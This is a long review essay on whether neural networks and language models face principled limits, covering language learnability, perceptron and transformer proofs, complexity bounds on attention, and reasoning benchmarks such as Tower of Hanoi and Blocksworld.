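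The 2018 failure was therefore specific to particular networks and their training. The later success shows that a learner can learn the structural rule without a built-in ban on rules about word order, though it doesn't show that children learn it this way. In his commentary, McCoy points out that networks do less well when trained on a realistic amount of language, citing 2023 work that trained them on speech addressed to children.

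Futrell and Mahowald accept that learners need a bias, but dispute the assumption that it must be a restriction that makes most grammars unavailable to the learner. Statisticians used to expect that a network flexible enough to memorize its training data would generalize badly. In practice, very large networks often generalize better than more restricted ones, apparently because training steers them toward simple solutions without forbidding complicated ones. Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski object that these supposedly soft preferences depend on fixed features of a network's design and are therefore hard constraints. Every learner has some fixed limits, but these networks' limits are so wide that they explain little about which grammar a network will learn.

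### Languages that no child could learn

If Universal Grammar restricts what children can learn, some languages should be impossible for them. In a *New York Times* essay in 2023, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Their evidence was a 2020 study in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on unnatural languages.

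Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, tested the claim in 2024. They trained networks with the GPT-2 design on English and on several altered versions of it. One version shuffled the words of each sentence in a fixed way that depended on the sentence's length. Another put an agreement marker exactly four tokens (words or pieces of words) after the verb, much as if the *-s* of *walks* had to appear four words later. The networks learned real English faster than the altered versions.

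Bowers and Mitchell point out that the hardest version put the words in random order, which left no structure to learn. Another hard version used a different order for each sentence length, so the networks had to learn many languages at once. They say that the networks learned several of the other versions almost as easily as English, and that this alone shows the networks to be poor models of children. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version was harder than English. These descriptions can both be true, since a small gap in every comparison refutes "equal facility" but is much weaker than the barrier that Chomsky's theory predicts.

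The linguist Tim Hunter raised a different objection, that the study compared the wrong rules. It compared a rule that counts words with ordinary English, where the marker sits on the verb itself. A network that only preferred to keep related things close together would therefore favor English. A fairer test of whether networks prefer rules based on phrases would compare "put the marker four words after the verb" with "put the marker after the phrase that follows the verb", since both rules separate the marker from the verb.

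Later results are mixed. Imry Ziv and colleagues found that language models learn partly reversed languages without trouble, and Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues found that models do equally well on scientific text written forwards and backwards. Reversing a whole text keeps every phrase together, though, so it is a weak test of whether a model relies on phrases. A 2025 study by Xiulin Yang and colleagues covered several languages, and the two sides cite it for opposite conclusions. Ethan Wilcox, who co-wrote that study, and the psychologist Elissa Newport write that models do seem to prefer natural languages, but less strongly than people do, which is probably the fairest summary. Children who meet a language that breaks a common pattern often change the language to fit the pattern.

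It is also unclear whether adults would pass the test. Both sides cite a 2003 experiment in which Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught people real Italian rules and impossible ones. Futrell and Mahowald point out that people learned the impossible rules about as fast and as accurately as the real ones. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the brain scans, which showed that a network including Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. Judged by accuracy alone, these adults would look as indifferent to the distinction as the critics say language models are.

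A network can also acquire a much stronger preference for some languages over others. In 2020 McCoy and colleagues used meta-learning to train a network on many artificial languages whose syllables followed an established linguistic theory. The network could then learn a new language's syllable pattern from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. It could still learn patterns that the theory rules out, but only with far more data. This is evidence against any claim that networks by their nature treat all languages alike, though the researchers had to build the theory into the training languages.

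### The best case for the skeptics

Several of the 2026 commentaries don't depend on Chomsky's two sentences. They accept that language models produce good English and ask what this can tell us about people.

The most obvious difference between language models and people is how much language they learn from. Wilcox and Newport estimate that a large language model trains on 30 trillion words and that a person encounters roughly 100 million, a ratio of 300,000 to 1. Smaller models trained on human-sized amounts of text have so far fallen short of people. Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt add that infants of 18 months already relate a question word to a distant position in the sentence.

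Lidz and Howitt also doubt that the models have learned the right generalizations. English speakers reject "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" because *what* cannot belong to a clause inside "the claim that ...". The same restriction rules out sentences in other constructions, such as "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need". Linguists explain all these cases with one abstract structure. In 2024 Howitt and colleagues gave a language model extra training on grammatical sentences like "It was syntax that the humans needed". The model learned the restriction for sentences of that form but stopped applying it to another construction, "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need". That should not happen if the model has a single general rule.

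Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman argue that children do things that more data would not explain. Deaf children at a school in Nicaragua created a sign language, and each new group of pupils added grammar that was missing from the signing they saw. Language models learn to reproduce the patterns in their data, and it is uncertain whether they could enrich a language like this. Children and models also learn words in a different order. Children begin mostly with names for objects and learn *the* and *of* late, although they hear these words most often, while periods, commas and *the* dominate a model's early output. Children also become worse at learning grammar around puberty, whereas a model that has learned one language learns a second one faster.

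Skeptics also object that a good predictor need not explain anything. Philip Resnik imagines aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists. He sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips grant that a word's probability is a good predictor of its reading difficulty, but say that it accounts poorly for the difficulty of complicated syntax and leaves out what the mind does at each step. This old distinction between doing something and explaining it is probably the skeptics' best argument.

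Elliot Murphy and colleagues go further, saying that networks can mimic language because they can approximate any function, much as Ptolemy's astronomy could match any planet's path by adding more circles. They also list many things that language models fail to learn. These two complaints are hard to reconcile. A network that could learn anything equally well would have no characteristic failures. If a network learns some patterns more easily than others, what it learns from English is evidence about English.

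### Limits of today's models and limits in principle

The replies about data start with how to count it. Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, mentions a standard training collection in which one 61-word sentence appears more than 60,000 times. A simple count treats these repeats as 3.5 million words, almost a year of a child's experience. He suspects that large collections help partly because they are more varied, and that children learn from fewer words because speech comes with intonation, gestures and visible surroundings. This could explain part of the gap between children and models, but nobody has yet closed it by supplying models with these things.

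The gap also does not show that grammar is what the networks lack. Futrell and Mahowald report that building sentence structure into networks makes learning somewhat more efficient but leaves the networks far behind children. Bowers and Mitchell mention a similar result from an experiment in which McCoy and a colleague gave a language model a bias towards certain formal structures. They think the bias did not greatly reduce the amount of data the model needed, yet they still attribute the gap to a lack of innate, human-like biases. They may be right, but the experiment does not support them unless the researchers chose the wrong bias.

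Futrell and Mahowald concede that models and children learn along different paths. They claim only that a model can show what is learnable and suggest how a brain might represent it. They would want to study Resnik's aliens too, because even a different solution to the same problem would test assumptions about what the problem requires. This is a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't support any quick inference from a model's success to how people learn.

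More broadly, they warn against what they call the "As Good As It Gets Assumption", which treats the limits of current models, or of current research on them, as limits in principle. Most studies have used written English and models that neither hear speech nor pursue goals in conversation, but researchers can change all of this. As a historical example, they cite Pinker and Prince's long criticism of the 1986 network's odd code for sounds, a code that later networks dropped. The example is a little unfair, because Pinker and Prince had not ruled out every network.

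The criticism applies better to Bolhuis and colleagues, who conclude that a language model may quack like a duck but "in its current probabilistic form, it can never be one". "Current" limits the claim to a class of models, but "never" makes it sound permanent. Ahuja and colleagues changed only the training objective and the type of network, and trained networks that learned a rule earlier ones had missed. It is unclear whether Bolhuis and colleagues would count that as a new form.

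The warning could also become an excuse, since defenders of language models can always blame a failure on the current models. Futrell and Mahowald avoid this by saying what would count against their optimism. They would find it informative if some grammatical structures could not be learned from the amount of data a human receives, or if no model could be made to follow a child's path. Experiments with small models can test both possibilities. The results so far favor the skeptics on how much data models need, but they don't show that models will always fall short.

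## Mathematical proofs of what perceptrons and transformers cannot compute

An experiment in which networks fail is evidence about the networks tested. A proof can cover every network of a given design, including those nobody has built yet, so it is the strongest kind of claim about a class of networks. But it applies only to networks that meet its conditions, and researchers have often got around such proofs by dropping one of the conditions.

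### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

In the imaginary dialect, verbs took *-ed* if they began with *s-* or ended in *-ing*, but not if they did both. This rule is an instance of exclusive-or, a function that is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose a single-layer perceptron gives its inputs the weights *a* and *b*, and turns on when their weighted sum exceeds a threshold *t*. To compute exclusive-or, it must meet four conditions.

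| Inputs that are on | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Off | 0 ≤ t |
| Only the first | On | a > t |
| Only the second | On | b > t |
| Both | Off | a + b ≤ t |

The conditions for "on" add up to a + b > 2t, and the conditions for "off" add up to a + b ≤ 2t. No numbers satisfy both, so no training procedure can find suitable weights.

### Parity and connectedness

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved results of this kind for a more capable machine. Its input was a picture of black and white points. A layer of detectors connected the picture to the output unit, and each detector could compute any yes-or-no function of the points it received. Training changed only the weights from the detectors to the output unit. A single detector that receives two points can compute their exclusive-or, so the important restriction was on how many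 points each detector could receive.

Parity is the question of whether the number of black points in a picture is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its detectors receives input from every point.

To see why, suppose that no detector receives more than *k* points. If black counts as 1 and white as 0, we can write each detector's output as a sum of products of at most *k* points. For example, the exclusive-or of *x* and *y* is x + y − 2xy. The total that reaches the output unit therefore contains no product of more than *k* points. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so if some set of weights works, we can average the totals over every rearrangement of the points and get a total that also works. This average is a polynomial of degree at most *k* in the number of black points, *m*, so its graph can cross the threshold at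 most *k* times.

In a picture with four points, the total has to be low when *m* is 0, high at 1, low at 2, high at 3 and low at 4. It crosses between low and high four times, so some detector must receive all four points. By the same reasoning, a picture with a million points needs a detector that receives all million.

Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron cannot compute connectedness, meaning whether all the black points form a single piece, if each detector receives only points from a small region. Imagine three long horizontal lines, one above another, with a short vertical link at each end that joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom line. The figure is a single piece if one link goes up and the other goes down. Otherwise, the top or bottom line is disconnected. No detector covers both ends, so the output unit can only add a contribution from the left to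 a contribution from the right, and the four combinations lead to the same contradiction as exclusive-or. Detectors that can receive points from anywhere don't solve the problem, because the number of points they need grows without limit as pictures get larger.

### The guess about more layers

Minsky and Papert had no such theorems about networks with several trainable layers. They wrote of their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. They doubted whether the attractive features of the single-layer perceptron, such as its guaranteed learning procedure, would carry over. They could not have meant that extra layers add no computing power, since Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function. The book helped discourage American funding agencies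 from supporting network research, although its theorems were no reason to give up on deeper networks.

The guess was wrong. In 1986 Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used back-propagation to train small networks with hidden layers on exclusive-or and parity. A network can compute parity with one hidden unit per input. The first unit turns on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. Their weights to the output unit alternate between 1 and −1, so the total is 1 − 1 = 0 when two inputs are on and 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 when three are on.

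The theorems remained true. This solution does not violate the parity theorem, because every hidden unit receives every input. If each hidden unit received only a few inputs, the network would be a perceptron of the kind Minsky and Papert studied, and back-propagation could not make it compute parity. Units with two inputs each can compute parity if there are enough layers. They compute the parity of pairs of points, then of pairs of results. But eight points take three stages and sixteen take four, so the network has to get deeper as the picture gets larger.

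### Parity in transformers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input. Fifty years after *Perceptrons*, Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that some transformers cannot compute parity for all input lengths. His result is strongest for hard attention, in which each head takes information only from the position with the highest score.

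The proof fixes a small share of the string's symbols, chosen to get the highest scores from many heads at once. Those heads then pass on no information about most of the other symbols. Repeating this for each layer leaves an output that depends on at most *c* symbols, where *c* stays the same however long the string is. In a long enough string, at least one unfixed symbol has no effect on the output. Changing it from 0 to 1 changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the answer must be wrong for one of the two strings.

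The same method shows that these transformers cannot check whether all the brackets in a string close correctly. This task is a simple model of clauses nested inside clauses. But the method does not apply to every task. A hard-attention transformer can check that a string contains only 1s, because a head only needs to find a single 0 to reject the string. Parity is harder because fixing the values of a few symbols never settles the answer.

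In practice, transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. For soft attention, Hahn had to assume that the network's functions are smooth, meaning roughly that a small change in input can cause only a proportionally small change in output. The influence of any one symbol then shrinks as the string gets longer. If a head gives 1,000 bits equal weight, changing one bit moves the average by only 0.001. The network may still give the right answer, but with a probability that approaches 50 percent.

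Hahn found these limits surprising given how well transformers handle language. He suggested that models too weak for the formal languages of theoretical linguistics can still approximate natural language well. This is plausible, because the theorem concerns strings of unlimited length, and people rarely nest clauses more than a few levels deep.

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a transformer that computes parity with perfect accuracy. It uses soft rather than hard attention, so Hahn's strongest result does not apply. A soft attention head can measure the share of 1s in a string, which depends on every bit. To counter the shrinking confidence, Chiang and Cholak added layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed spread. Layer normalization can magnify a tiny difference by any amount, which violates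 the smoothness assumption, and it brought the network's confidence as close to certainty as they wanted.

Their construction proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. They also found that transformers could fail on an even simpler task, deciding whether a string starts with 1, when the strings were longer than those in training, though a simple change helped.

Other researchers have compared transformers with circuits made of logic gates. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), any hard-attention transformer can be simulated by a circuit in the class AC⁰, which has a fixed number of layers and uses only AND, OR and NOT gates. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity. A larger class, TC⁰, also has gates that turn on when most of their inputs are on, and it can compute parity. *On the Expressive Power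 of Transformers* (2026) concludes that essentially all known results place transformers inside TC⁰ if they must answer without writing out intermediate steps.

Many computer scientists think TC⁰ circuits cannot track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, but nobody has proved it. Claims that transformers cannot do such tasks in one pass therefore depend on an unproved assumption, unlike Hahn's theorem about hard attention.

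### What chain of thought adds

All these limits apply to a transformer that must answer as soon as it has read the input. A language model that writes a chain of thought first can use each step in the next one. Given the string 1011, it can write "odd, odd, even, odd", the parity after each bit. Each word depends only on the previous word and the next bit, so a longer string takes more steps, but the steps don't get harder.

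William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied how much writing out intermediate steps helps transformers in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), they found that the gain depends on the number of steps. If that number can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by such a power. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. In the proofs, the transformer typically writes down the machine's state and memory after every step.

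This removes the limit on what a fixed transformer can compute, but each step requires extra computation. Researchers have therefore begun to prove how many steps particular tasks need, as in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025). As with Chiang and Cholak's network, even if suitable weights exist, a model may not learn to use its steps well.

### Whether learning from people is intractable

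A more ambitious proof concerns learning by any system, whatever its design. In 2024 van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic amount of computing can solve large cases. They concluded that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

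In a problem called AI-by-Learning, a learner receives examples of situations and of how people behave in them, and has to produce a program that behaves suitably in such situations more often than random choice would. The standard is very low. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours suit a situation, random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time, and the program has to beat that by only a small margin. The theorem is that no tractable method can solve this problem.

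The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already consider intractable. The task is to tell whether a short program fits some data perfectly or whether no reasonably short program does better than chance. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve this problem, because we could give the method the data and test the program it produced on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, we would know that a short program fits the data perfectly, and if the method kept producing programs that didn't, we would conclude that none does.

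*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) objects that this proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The reduction works only if the learner can handle whatever data Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, including data that no person would produce. Data from human behaviour may have structure that makes them easier to learn. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human data are hard to learn. They would also have to consider the inductive biases of particular learning systems, since a system may be well suited to human data even if it fails on other data.

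I find it hard to see how the theorem survives as a claim about people.

 

The definition of AI-by-Learning uses nothing specific to human beings. If a thermostat's behaviour replaced a person's, the same proof would show that learning to imitate a thermostat is intractable. Chalmers made a similar complaint about Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose argument against some networks seemed to apply to all of them. People are far more complicated than thermostats, as defenders of the theorem can reply, but the proof doesn't use that fact and supports the narrower conclusion that no tractable method can learn from every possible source of data.

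### A hardness assumption that failed

Other proofs concern the time it takes to compute attention. The standard method compares every position in a text with every other, so 1,000 positions require a million comparisons and 2,000 require four million. Several papers proved that no method can be much faster on all inputs if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true.

SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most *k* variables. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Under SETH, no algorithm can stay much faster than trying them all as *k* grows. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is a *k* for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).

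*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, September 2026) proved the most sweeping of these bounds. It applies to methods whose running time grows as n^1.99 or any other power of *n* below 2. If the values being averaged lie between 0 and 1, always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2. Under SETH, no method this fast can guarantee a smaller error on every input.

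The next month, OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms that solve k-SAT in less than exponential time for every fixed *k*. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's running time grows roughly as 2^(n log log n/√(log n)), which eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive *c*. This refutes both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis. Fortnow adds that the consequences researchers drew from the two hypotheses need not be false. The attention proofs still correctly show that SETH would make fast attention impossible, but because SETH is false, they no longer support the conclusion that it is impossible.

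Every attention bound stated under SETH has lost that support, but most of the reasoning can start from a different assumption. The proofs typically go from SETH to the orthogonal vectors problem, and from there to attention. The orthogonal vectors problem asks whether, given two lists of *n* vectors made of 0s and 1s, some vector in one list shares no 1 with some vector in the other. For example, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) share none. We can check a pair by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the products, which gives 0 only if they share no 1. Attention scores are computed from queries and keys in the same way. If one list supplies the queries and the other, with its signs reversed, supplies the keys, then a pair with no shared 1 scores 0 and every other pair scores less. Attention gives the most weight to the highest scores, so a fast way to compute it could also be used to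 find such pairs quickly.

*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) derives its bounds mainly from this problem. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) uses it together with the problem of finding the largest product between two lists of vectors. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, state a bound of this second type under the orthogonal vectors hypothesis alone. Haverbeck and colleagues based their bound on the difficulty of finding a nearly closest pair of vectors. Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams proved in 2019 that a much faster algorithm for that problem exists only if one exists for orthogonal vectors, so the bound from Haverbeck and colleagues can rest on the same hypothesis.

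That hypothesis is still open. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, points out that a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would refute SETH, but refuting SETH is not known to give such an algorithm. He also proves, without assuming any unproven hypothesis, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates cannot do much better than checking every pair, if the vectors are long enough. Like the perceptron theorems, this result applies only to a restricted class of machines.

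The hypothesis has lost other support, however. For longer vectors, researchers had also derived it from the Hyperclique Hypothesis, which concerns a search problem on generalized graphs. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted the Hyperclique Hypothesis in November with a proof almost entirely due to AI. The remaining support is mostly that nobody has found a much faster algorithm, and people had believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis for similar reasons. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier listing his reasons for believing it and two related conjectures. His reasons were his own opinion and the many failed attempts to find faster algorithms, which he noted were not mathematical evidence. All three conjectures were disproved in October 2026.

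None of this makes attention faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Huang and Chen found a faster method for attention, but its advantage depends on short vectors. Its running time grows roughly as n^1.33 with four or five numbers per vector, but their formula gives about n^1.94 with 64, a common size in language models.

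Fischer argues that researchers should treat hardness hypotheses as markers of what they currently know how to do, not as dogmas. If a faster algorithm for some problem would refute a hypothesis, they should try to refute the hypothesis first. Anyone hoping for an n^1.9 attention method that works on every input should therefore start with orthogonal vectors, because the method would solve that problem too.

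## Failed reasoning tests read as permanent limits, 2019 to 2026

Most of the recent claims that language models cannot do something are based on failed tests rather than proofs. Treating a low score as a lasting limit also requires a reason to expect later models to fail, and that reason can be wrong even when the score is accurate.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone described a common way to misread such scores, which is to treat poor performance as a lack of competence. Competence is what a system knows or can work out, while performance is what it does on a given occasion. People who know English lose track of very long sentences, but linguists don't conclude that they lack the grammar. Firestone argued that a fair comparison between people and machines has to make such allowances for both, with comparable tasks and constraints.

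A defender could use the distinction to excuse any failure by saying that the ability is there but hidden. A good check is to remove the suspected obstacle from the test without supplying the ability being tested. If the model still fails, the obstacle does not fully explain the failure.

### Multiplying three-digit numbers

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues gave language models tasks that take many small steps, including multiplication. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59 percent of the time, and ChatGPT did so 55 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. The researchers then trained GPT-3, an older model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, much as networks had failed on longer commands in SCAN. Training it on fully worked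 examples did not help with the larger problems.

They gave two reasons to expect the failures to last. The first was that the models match patterns instead of following a procedure. The last digit of 123 × 456 depends only on 3 × 6 = 18, so a model can learn to write 8 without doing the rest of the calculation. The models did learn shortcuts of this kind. When they multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a problem size absent from training, 82.3 percent of their correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

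The other reason was that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 100 steps right about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Dziri and colleagues proved that under assumptions like these, failure becomes almost certain as problems grow.

The proof covers any procedure that makes occasional mistakes, including a person working with pencil and paper. It also assumes that later steps rarely undo an error. Suppose each step has a 1 percent chance of introducing an error and a 0.1 percent chance of undoing one. The proof then limits success on very long problems to 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9 percent. If the chance of undoing an error rises to 9 percent, the limit rises to 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent. The argument is therefore weaker for models that check and correct their own work, though the proof is still valid.

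The training method also mattered. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi, who had also co-written *Faith and Fate*, and Stuart Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a transformer far smaller than GPT-3, on worked examples and gradually removed the intermediate steps. The network then multiplied nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy without writing any steps. This refutes the idea that transformers cannot learn to multiply long numbers, but not the finding that GPT-3 failed to extend what it learned to longer numbers than it had trained on, since Deng's network had trained on nine-digit numbers.

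Ito and colleagues still called poor algorithmic reasoning a "glaring limitation" of AI systems in 2024. They also pointed out that researchers use "length generalization" to mean both multiplying bigger numbers and handling more numbers in a single expression, which requires more operations in sequence. A model could improve at one without improving at the other.

By late 2026, three-digit multiplication was no longer an obstacle for leading models. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released that September, scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Dziri and colleagues had been fairly careful about the future. They wrote that transformers "may" have fundamental weaknesses, and said they lacked the budget and access to test this with more training or the largest models.

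### Planning with blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University made a stronger claim about planning. In their best-known test, Blocksworld, a solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems, which had three to five blocks. When the researchers disguised the problems by replacing words such as *stack* with unrelated ones, GPT-4 solved almost none, although the rules were the same.

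Kambhampati and colleagues concluded in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models cannot plan by themselves. They argued that a model spends roughly the same computation on each word it writes, however hard the problem is, so it can't be searching through possible plans and its successes must come mostly from recalling similar ones. They recommended using a separate program to check the model's suggestions.

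Later that year, Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The model solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24 percent of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 moves.

The original reason doesn't apply well to o1, because a model that writes more words on harder problems also does more computation on them. Some of the theorems about transformers don't apply to chain of thought for the same reason. The group treated o1 as a new kind of system, which let them keep their claim about ordinary language models. That is consistent, but someone who had read only "LLMs Can't Plan" would not have expected OpenAI to get such a result from a language model within months.

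*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a well-known conventional planning program. Disguising the words in the problems still lowered the scores of every language model tested, though less than in earlier studies. This is the best remaining evidence for the group's diagnosis, because the change in wording wouldn't affect a solver that relied only on the rules. But people would probably do worse on the disguised problems too, and nobody would conclude that they can't plan.

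### Tower of Hanoi and the length of an answer

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published the most widely discussed claim of this kind. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles of increasing size. Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their length limits. The researchers took this as a sign of an inherent limit and suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers".

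One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. A player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the *n* − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, then the largest disc to the target peg, then the smaller discs on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

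| Discs | Fewest moves | Tokens to list them, at ten per move | Chance of a perfect list if each move is 99.9 percent reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97 percent |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77 percent |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36 percent |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2 percent |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically none |

A low score on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with many discs can have little to do with understanding the puzzle. Choosing the next move is no harder with 15 discs than with five, but the solution is much longer. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 64,000 tokens, so neither could have listed all the moves for 15 discs. Even without that limit, a solver that knew the method but made an average of one mistake per thousand moves would usually fail at ten discs.

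Lawsen (2025) made this objection within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Instead of a list of moves, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all the answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure.

Lawsen also found a plain mistake in another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases in their tests and marked every model wrong on them.

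Shojaee and colleagues later removed these cases, along with towers of more than 12 discs. They explain that from six pairs on, the puzzle needs a boat for four, which changes its structure. This indirectly concedes that the old version was impossible. But they had a good answer to the main objection. The models began to fail at seven or eight discs, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,500 tokens. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models could have run out of space.

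Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models misjudge how much they can write and stop early. One model's output had included the statement that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early explains a list that breaks off, but not an illegal move near the beginning. A steady error rate doesn't explain the pattern either, because the first mistake would then come after about the same number of moves on average, however many discs there were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12.

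The short program is weaker evidence than it looks, because textbooks have printed it for decades and a model could reproduce it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues had also given the models the algorithm and asked them only to carry it out, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Both results could come from a system that knows the method but can't apply it reliably hundreds of times in a row.

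In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models failed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle because the answer was too long to write out. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. The model still had to work out the moves, and it failed at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often moving discs back and forth without making progress.

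In River Crossing, by contrast, the same model reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of crossings work. So the result at six pairs was the testers' error, but some of the model's trouble with Hanoi was real.

### Carrying out long procedures

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) reports a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers worked around the earlier failures by splitting the task into single moves and asking for each one repeatedly until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. They also threw out answers that showed warning signs of an error.

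Voting is so effective because a wrong answer needs several more votes than the right one to win. Suppose a model chooses the right move 99 percent of the time and makes the same mistake otherwise. If an answer needs a lead of four votes, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million (99⁴) contests. Over a million moves, the chance of any error is roughly 1 percent. This assumes that errors are independent, so voting won't help if the model gets a certain move wrong nearly every time.

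The system refutes the prediction that errors must ruin any long task for a language model. People designed the voting and the way the task was divided into steps, so the result doesn't show that a model can manage a million moves alone.

Without tools, models still fail on long procedures. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats Apple's argument with nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on problems that take many exact operations in sequence. The models solved 1 percent of the longest problems without tools and 88 percent when they could write and run code.

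The main remaining disagreement is whether the second figure should count. Shojaee and colleagues think it should not. They compare the models to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and is testing whether the student understands the subject. That is reasonable if the question is what happens inside the network. But a person who had to list 32,767 moves would also want a computer, and few people would call that a failure to reason. The 1 percent score is good evidence that today's models can't do long exact calculations unaided, but it is poor evidence about what people can use them for.

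### Three versions of ARC

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, began a longer series of tests with *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns limited experience into new skills. He argued that skill at a task is not intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

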